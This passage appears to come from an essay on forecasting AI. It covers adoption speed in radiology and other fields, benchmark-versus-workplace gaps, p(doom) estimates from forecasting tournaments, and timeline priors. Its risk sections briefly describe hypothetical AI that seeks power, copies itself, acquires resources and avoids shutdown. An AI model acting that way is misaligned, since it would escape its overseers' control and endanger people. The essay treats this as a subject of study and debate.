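Doctors can also adopt software before it is useful, as they did with an earlier generation. The FDA approved computer-aided reading of mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the US health program for older people, paid radiologists $7 more per scan for using it. By 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a comparison of 43 clinics, the seven that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Adoption was fast because doctors were paid to use the software, so medicine is not always slow to adopt new tools.

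Current rules and insurance practices discourage diagnosis by software alone. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor, because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and one sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, got around the lack of coverage by insuring the product itself and promising to reimburse clinics for its mistakes.

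European regulators have begun to relax the rule that a radiologist must make the final read. In September 2026 the German company Vara obtained the first EU certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so this could save radiologists a lot of work. But Vara's main study, of 463,094 women, tested radiologists with AI support, not AI working alone, and whether anyone uses the AI without a radiologist will depend on each country's screening guidelines.

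Even reliable and fully insured software might not have reduced the number of radiologists, because faster reading leads doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, and none were laid off. Imaging per insured American rose 60% from 2000 to 2008.

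Demand can easily absorb a gain of this kind, as a rough calculation shows. A study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, a radiologist could handle the same patients in 82% of a working day, and a 22% rise in patients would fill the day again. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that 36% is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study counted meals as working time and included radiologists who mostly perform procedures. If interpretation took 60% of the day, the number of patients would have to rise by 43% to fill the time saved.

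Hinton's forecast was wrong for several reasons. AI could read some images well within his ten years, but it was less reliable in hospitals than in tests, regulators and insurers still wanted a doctor, and cheaper reading raised demand. Better models would be more reliable in hospitals and might eventually persuade regulators and insurers that a doctor isn't needed. But they would also make reading cheaper, which would keep raising demand for radiologists until AI could do nearly all of the job.

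### Decades, or faster

Narayanan and Kapoor build this pattern into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them each have their own speed limit. A company can improve a model in months, but in high-stakes work people learn whether a system is safe mostly by using it cautiously, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a central steam engine with a central electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too.

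People who expect faster change reply that AI may speed up its own adoption. Electricity needed wires, new buildings and trained electricians, while AI reaches customers over connections they already have. It can also write the software that links it to a company's systems and teach staff to use it. The more a system can do alone, the less an employer has to reorganise around it, because hiring an AI that works like a remote employee doesn't require a new kind of office. On this view, the history of electricity is a good guide to how AI that helps with tasks will be adopted, but not AI that can do whole jobs.

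This reply has limits in medicine. An AI could write an application to a regulator in an afternoon, but Vara's technology chief credits its certification to seven years of monitoring in real clinics, and no AI can produce seven years of patient outcomes in less time. The reply works for content moderation, where machines make 94% of decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. One company decides whether to use the software, nobody needs a licence, and a single mistake does little harm. Adoption speed has varied too much between fields for a general rule about "AI", whether fast or slow, to hold.

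Several recent forecasts of AI adoption were too low, as many forecasts of test scores had been. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, which assumed very fast progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

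But Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. This is consistent with the revenue figure, since a hundred billion dollars is about a third of 1% of an American economy of some $30 trillion, and customers in other countries pay part of it. Revenue can also be much less than what AI is worth to users, or more if many are only experimenting.

The GDP result does little to settle the argument, because both sides predicted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, and *AI 2027* puts the upheaval in 2027 and after. Revenue is better evidence, and it mildly favors faster adoption. The share of work tasks that AI assists with could become the most useful measure. Todd forecast 12% by 2027. If the share reaches that by the end of that year, it will have grown by about 45% a year since 2025, and at that rate it would reach half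 around the end of 2031. Growth would probably slow before then, and assisting with a task is much less than doing it, but adoption would still be fast compared with that of electricity.

### Work inside the AI companies

AI companies are the easiest place for AI to spread. Their staff know the systems well, and no regulator or insurer has to approve each use. If institutions were the only thing slowing AI down, its performance at these companies should be close to its performance on tests. Naam argued in November 2026 that the two are far apart.

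Naam used AI models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability to estimate their time horizons on METR's scale, then compared the estimates with what OpenAI and Google had published about the work their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times either company's figure. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

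A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on tests, they would reach today's test level in about three years at METR's old seven-month doubling time, or in less than two years at a four-month doubling time. The gap would then delay a forecast, not refute it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

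The true gap may be smaller, for several reasons. Naam converted the long horizons from another scale, and the longest are above the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May. Naam also lists three objections from critics: that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at an 80% standard. If one task in ten is impossible for anyone, an AI has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80%, and if more than one in five is impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

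AI with a short reliable horizon can also be useful for longer work. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reports that agents at OpenAI complete tasks lasting four to eight hours, although people had to step in on more than half of the successful ones. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. Waymo's remote staff also step in when needed, and its service has still grown.

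Naam's comparison weakens the version of the normal-technology argument in which it is mainly institutions that slow adoption, because these companies have few institutional obstacles. But it supports the part about reliability. In hospitals, on roads and in AI laboratories, systems did worse on ordinary work than on tests, and people stayed involved to deal with the difference.

### What kind of forecast a date is

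A date for transformative AI can be a forecast of capability or of adoption, depending on the definition. Karnofsky's detailed definition is mostly about capability, while his rough definition and Cotra's requirement of much faster economic growth are about effects. Forecasting when those effects will occur requires a capability forecast, an estimate of how long the capability will take to be widely used, and some reason to think that wide use would have effects that large.

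Most published timelines focus almost entirely on what AI will be able to do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most paid work by 2035, and a 40% chance that, if so, effects on the scale of the industrial revolution would follow within five years. The chance of both is 20%. AI that arrives after 2035 and spreads quickly would make such effects by 2040 somewhat more likely, but someone who quotes 2035 as the median date for transformative AI has assumed no delay between the capability and its effects.

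The delay between a new AI capability and its use is probably shortest when AI companies use AI to do AI research, because the developer and the user are the same firm. Forecasters who expect transformative AI early usually rely on this kind of use, and METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research gives them some support. But faster AI research only increases capability. The resulting systems would still have to produce or change something in the rest of the economy, where self-driving cars need a safety record and someone must be accountable for a medical diagnosis. Much more capable AI might shorten those delays, but no past case is similar enough to show by how much.

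## Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

People who study AI also publish estimates of the chance that it will wipe out humanity, often called p(doom). These are much harder to check than forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, which will eventually prove right or wrong. The estimates also vary enormously. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

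### Why nobody can score them

In a 2024 essay for Normal Tech, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk from AI with the risk of human extinction from an asteroid. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk even though such an impact has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a record of smaller AI takeovers to extrapolate from, or a reliable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

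Extinction can also happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. As with Tetlock's forecasts of nuclear war, any score calculated in 2100 will favor whoever gave the lowest probability, even if humanity survived only by luck. Researchers could instead judge forecasters on how well they predict possible early signs of catastrophe, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call such signs "elusive" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022).

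A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that the second never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events, the second forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − *q*)², where *q* is the true probability. Averaged over all events, the difference is about 0.0000003. Luck affects scores so much more than this that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell which forecaster was better, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

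Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough, about 1,000 of them on rare events. A test of that size is feasible in principle, but it would only detect forecasters who never give probabilities below 1%. Detecting someone who never goes below 1 in 10,000 would take about a hundred times as many rare events.

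### What forecasters said in 2022

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risk of two outcomes: extinction, in which AI reduces the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

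| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Individual estimates differed far more than the medians. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

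Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of this gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption.

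The superforecasters' answers imply that their estimate of extinction risk should now be higher. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they gave artificial general intelligence only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected it by 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The two surveys used different definitions, but a superforecaster who accepted the 2047 date and kept to the 2022 reasoning would put the risk of extinction closer to 1% than to 0.2%.

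Four months of debate did little to change either group's views. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement blamed team loyalty and slow written discussion, in which replies could take more than a week. According to Karger and colleagues, the people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations are all close to zero, so accuracy on those questions gives readers no reason to lean toward higher or lower risk estimates. The test was weak, though, because the worried participants differed from the others mainly on the long-range questions.

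The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Giving the experts' estimate 2.5 times as much weight, as their accuracy in forecasting AI test results suggests, raises the average estimate of extinction risk only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

Participants who were good at predicting one another's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the expert figure comes from five people and the superforecasters' advantage over experts on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known.

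### Sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller and more intensive debate that the institute held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly through Open Philanthropy staff and the effective altruism movement. The two sides spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs on video calls. They were looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

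The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the political response to recent AI progress as the reason.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group, and each side could summarise the other's case well. This makes it harder to explain the dispute by ignorance, even though *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are the least concerned.

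One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

No question could have done much better for the sceptics, because a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%. A surprising event could still change a sceptic's mind a great deal, but to be consistent the sceptic must think such an event unlikely.

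The two sides agreed on more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the disagreement was about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

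This stemmed from a disagreement about reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither side could show that its class was the right one.

### The case for disregarding the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these probabilities are guesses that governments should not use. They read the reasons that tournament participants gave and found ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run better. They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that someone else's unexplained estimate does not provide one. This matters most for measures with serious drawbacks, such as limits on releasing AI models openly.

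People also interpret these estimates differently. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as optimistic because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

They suspect that most estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule for deciding when to restrict people's freedom, but it does not show that the estimates are too high.

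Recht objects more broadly to warnings based on charts and simulations. He compares AI forecasts with overpopulation forecasts, including *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which relied on a computer model of the world economy. He says the model made rough arguments about exponential growth look scientific. He borrows the phrase "technologies of hubris" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, who uses it for methods that are supposed to control uncertainty by putting numbers on it. Such methods turn questions about values into technical ones, so only approved experts get a say.

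Recht also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who argues that research tends to widen political disputes because each side can always ask for more evidence. The two debates fit this description, since months of careful argument produced almost no agreement.

The comparison with *The Limits to Growth* is weaker as evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The book projected that growth would reach its limits within about a hundred years if the trends of 1972 continued, so it is too early to judge its main warning. Recht is more sympathetic to climate activists, who, he notes, also rely on exponential curves and simulations. A warning based on these methods can therefore still deserve attention. Recht's criticism also fits timelines and scenarios better than the tournament's estimates of extinction, which came mostly from judgement rather than models.

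### Acting without a reliable number

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for rare, distant events can be useful to policymakers. One reason is that anyone who decides whether to pay for a precaution is already acting on some probability, even if they never state it.

Suppose a safety measure would cost the world $100 billion and remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.125%. The median superforecaster and the median expert both put the risk higher than that, so both should support the measure. Someone who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower.

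This reply depends on the assumption that the measure would remove a hundredth of the risk, which is as much a guess as the probability of catastrophe. If the measure removed only a thousandth, the risk would have to exceed 1.25% for it to be worthwhile, and the two groups would disagree about whether it was.

Uncertainty about a risk is no reason to treat it as zero. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should act on the average, which is about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that this prediction about restrictions is itself a confident forecast, and that policies should also be good on balance if the risk is high.

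Another reader noticed a problem that affects every p(doom). Estimates of asteroid risk usually leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, so they give the risk if nobody acts. For AI, it is unclear what "doing nothing" would mean, because AI exists only if people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it a good product. The three participants who lowered their estimates because governments had begun to respond were partly accounting for precautions, so it would be a mistake to cite their lower numbers as evidence that precautions are unnecessary.

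Some researchers avoid relying on a single estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how high a risk of extinction a well-meaning planner should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests separating evidence from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one showing a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and a guess based on the visible faces would be 1/3. Similarly, an expert who says 25% could have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn would ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against one, which would tell a government more than the 25% does.

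Superforecasters and experts disagreed less about what to do than about the probabilities. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. One sceptic in the follow-up wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk.

### Numbers, authority and arguments

Estimates of catastrophic risk are too imprecise to support a decision that depends on the difference between a 0.4% and a 1% risk of extinction. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought that tournament participants would be less affected, but had no test to support this. Even superforecasters gave inconsistent answers. Their median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15%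 in at least one year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one.

The record also weakens claims to special authority, including those of people who are sure that the risk is negligible. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, and the experts were only somewhat better than they were at forecasting AI test results. Forecasters who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of risk. According to the EA Forum's summary of *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who predicts AI progress well. Such tracking works for AI progress, but so far it has not shown whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

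The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the question of catastrophic risk from AI into steps and gave each a probability. He thought there was a 65% chance that by 2070 people would be able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, and an 80% chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than ones that seek power but look attractive at 40%, and the chance that some would then seek power and cause enormous damage at 65%. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 14% that all four hold.

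The record of past forecasts bears mainly on the first step. One tournament team gave little weight to early dates because AI experts had a history of "extreme optimism", but several forecasts since then have underestimated the pace of progress. Raising the first step from 65% to 95% raises the result to about 20%. The difficulty of building safe AI is a technical question, and old predictions about telephones or famines contain almost no information about it. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen largely because farmers grew far more food than he expected, which is unrelated to whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves. Counting failed predictions of human extinction does not help either, because nobody would be alive to count a correct one.

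## Why uncertainty does not by itself mean a late date

Old forecasts give good reasons to distrust any exact date for transformative AI, and estimates of catastrophe are even less reliable. Some people go further and plan as though nothing dramatic will happen soon, which is itself a fairly confident forecast.

Tyler Cowen supplied most of the premises for this view in his 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution, though he doesn't accept the conclusion. In full, the argument runs:

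1. Nobody is good at predicting the long-term, or even medium-term, effects of a radical technology.
2. AI is a radical technology.
3. So every specific story about what AI will do is unlikely to come true.
4. When nobody can predict an event, it is reasonable to plan as though it will not happen.
5. So it is reasonable to plan as though AI will do nothing dramatic soon.

Cowen accepts the first three steps. He argues that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea that it would help bring about the scientific revolution or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and he recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. But he expects AI to upend many people's lives, and thinks the calm in which most living Americans grew up will end "probably pretty soon". *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, comes closer to the fourth step. It treats forecasts beyond about five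 years as almost useless for policy, and says that estimates of extinction from technology should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct.

The argument fails at the fourth step because "something dramatic happens" covers thousands of different stories, good and bad. Each story can be unlikely even when the chance that one of them comes true is high.

Cowen instead uses the first three steps to argue against slowing AI down. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the world is about to change with or without AI. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a reader's reply on LessWrong, objects that he uses the difficulty of long-term forecasts against technical arguments about immediate effects. An engineer can predict that a reactor design might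 melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gives the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" to the reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He says people reasoned this way about AI timelines for years, but when nobody has any idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

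He looks for a stronger version of Cowen's case and rejects three candidates, using the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The first starts from the low base rate of things that kill humanity. But alien starships have no base rate, and for AI people can choose the one they like. The risk looks near zero if they count the hundred or so major inventions since farming, none of which wiped out humanity, and near 100% if they count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species appeared and wiped out its predecessor. The second lists a hundred possible outcomes and gives each a 1% chance, so the estimated risk falls whenever someone thinks of another harmless reason for the starship's visit. The third treats whatever nobody has proved as false. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when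 there was also no evidence that it didn't.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is less secure. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability. That rule gives absurd results for dates, since a person who gives 50% to transformative AI by 2030 and 50% to transformative AI by 2040 gives it no chance of arriving in the 2030s. Total ignorance doesn't justify any particular number, high or low, and Alexander reached his 33% estimate of extinction from AI by thinking about the question for a long time. His complaint about Cowen still holds. Cowen calls the risk a "distant possibility", which could mean 1% or 10%, and we can't tell which from uncertainty alone.

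### "Fifty years away"

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses these cases to argue that a technology can seem just as distant two years before it arrives as fifty years before. A forecast of "fifty years" often means only that the forecaster doesn't see how to build the technology. Most people know less than the leading project does, so their sense of how hard the problem is is a poor guide to when that project will succeed.

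Yudkowsky chose two famous cases in which experts expected a technology to take longer than it did. He concedes that people who said flight was decades away were often right, and AI researchers have erred in both directions. His examples therefore show that feeling a technology is far off is weak evidence about when it will arrive, but they give no reason to expect it early.

One reader of the essay compares the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, the expected wait is 20 rolls, counting the one that shows the 1. If AI had a steady 5% chance of arriving each year, a rational forecaster would say "twenty years on average" every year until it came. So a forecast that stays twenty years away is not necessarily bad, and it is compatible with a 23% chance of arrival within five years.

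Yudkowsky tests confident sceptics by asking them about the near future, since someone who knows what AI won't do in thirty years should easily be able to name things it won't do in two. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered tentatively. One said that a robot could not empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said that programs then scoring 50–60% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, would not reach 80–90%. A few months later a new method scored about 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but closer to it.

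### What doubt does to a distribution

A forecaster who becomes less sure of a date should widen the forecast. Arrival times can't be negative but can be very long, so a convenient model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It needs a median, *m*, and a spread, *σ*. The chance of arrival within *t* years is

Φ(ln(*t*/*m*)/*σ*)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With a median of 15 years and a spread of 0.5, the chance of arrival within five years is Φ(−1.0986/0.5) = Φ(−2.197), or 1.4%. Doubling the spread makes it Φ(−1.0986), or 13.6%.

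| Spread *σ* | Within 5 years | Within 15 years | Within 30 years | Beyond 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 50% | 92% | 0.8% |
| 1.0 | 13.6% | 50% | 76% | 11.4% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 50% | 68% | 21% |

Greater uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive makes both very early and very late dates more likely. It makes arrival within 30 years less likely, which counts against being nearly sure that AI will transform the world by the 2050s. But it also makes arrival within five years about ten times as likely, and a wait of more than fifty years about fourteen times as likely.

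Uncertainty has the same effect on a sceptic's forecast. If the median is 50 years, the chance of arrival within ten years is less than 0.1% with a spread of 0.5, but 5% with a spread of 1.0. A sceptic who really believes that nobody can predict these things should therefore assign a higher probability to early arrival.

This argument holds the median fixed, so it assumes that the forecaster's best guess was reasonable and that only the range around it was too narrow. A reader who doubts the guess itself needs another basis for a forecast.

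### When humility does lengthen a timeline

Someone might decide that test scores, surveys and growth in computing power provide no reliable evidence about when AI will match people at every task. The remaining evidence is that researchers have tried since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and have not succeeded.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases. Assume that success has the same unknown chance every year, and that before any evidence all chances from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiplying the chances for several years in a row cancels most of the terms, so after 70 failures the chance of ten more is

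71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of success within the ten years is 10/81, or 12%. Under the rule, an event that has never happened still has a probability above zero, though a long run of failures makes that probability small.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the same calculation to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, given 64 years without success. He rejected this method because Laplace's assumption implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving by 1966, a more optimistic forecast than Herbert Simon's.

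Davidson replaced the 50% with much lower starting chances. He chose them by asking what would be reasonable for comparable undertakings, such as an ambitious but feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build. He favors a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If it is 1 in *X*, and failures count against it at the rate he prefers, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures is

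*m*/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *X* = 300, this gives 16/379, or 4%, for the 16 years to 2036. Setting *X* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again.

He also varied what counts as a trial. It can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in either the total work done by AI researchers or the computing power behind the largest systems. These are his results for AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low starting chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
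|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The unit used to count trials matters a great deal because researchers and computing power were both growing fast, so counting by either puts many trials in a few years. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 matters less, unless the starting chance is high. Davidson combined the versions, with a 10% weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he finds plausible give 1–18% by 2036 and 5–35% by 2100, and he calls the choice of inputs highly subjective.

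Decades of failure to build AGI lower these estimates surprisingly little. With a starting chance of 1 in 300, a 16-year period beginning in 1956 has a 5.1% chance of success, and 64 years of failure lower the chance for the next 16 years only to 4.2%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the starting guess. Davidson concludes that anyone below about 5% for 2036 must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the report, thinks the guess is meaningless because AI research had no clear first trial. Davidson answers that the method needs only a spread of probabilities over how much effort AGI will take, not real trials.

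A reader can also trust the evidence only partly. The next table shows the results for a forecast made at the end of 2026, using Davidson's formula with *X* = 300 and calendar years as the low prior.

| Forecast | Within 5 years | Within 25 years | After 50 years or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 15 years, spread 0.5 | 1.4% | 85% | 0.8% |
| Median 15 years, spread 1.0 | 13.6% | 70% | 11% |
| Low prior alone | 1.3% | 6% | 88% |
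| Half the second row, half the third | 7.5% | 38% | 50% |

Here, allowing for more uncertainty moves the median from 2041 to about 2076, but the chance of arrival within five years is still five times what the narrow forecast gave. A forecaster would have to discard nearly all the evidence to bring that chance back down to about 1%.

Ignoring all the evidence from AI's progress is hard to justify. Davidson designed the prior for an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Using the prior unchanged in 2026 implies that AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems, and its growing share of AI research work, carry no information about how close AGI is.

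### Responsible scepticism

Dan Williams makes a more careful case for a low prior. In a November 2026 essay, he writes that people who work on AI safety commonly expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, to become far more capable than any human soon afterwards, and then to transform the world very quickly. His general objection is that such things rarely happen, and that a claim about the largest and fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence.

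To get from Davidson's 8% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence about 12 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as it would be otherwise. Evidence that strong is hard to find but possible. The disagreement is then over how strong the recent evidence is. Settling it requires looking at AI itself rather than at the errors in forecasts made in 1967.

Williams calls his scepticism "responsible" because it accepts what AI can already do and doesn't assume that humans have some mysterious ability machines can never match. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so sceptics must allow that their opponents may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. At most, the sceptical arguments show that change will be slower and smaller than those opponents expect, not that it will go in a different direction.

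*Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) criticises the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi for calling the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". Hattiangadi's reason is that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström replies that nobody can fully specify an invention before someone makes it, so the same reasoning would have dismissed a 1901 forecast of powered flight. And if there were no basis for calling such an AI likely by 2030, there would be no basis for calling it unlikely either.

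### A forecast with weight at both ends

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been one of the best-informed people with late dates. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, his median for AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, while Ajeya Cotra's was 13 and Kokotajlo's was four. In 2025 he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu told Patel, a podcaster, that AGI would take another three decades. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He also gives about a 20% chance, or "10-20%" over three years in his own words, that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

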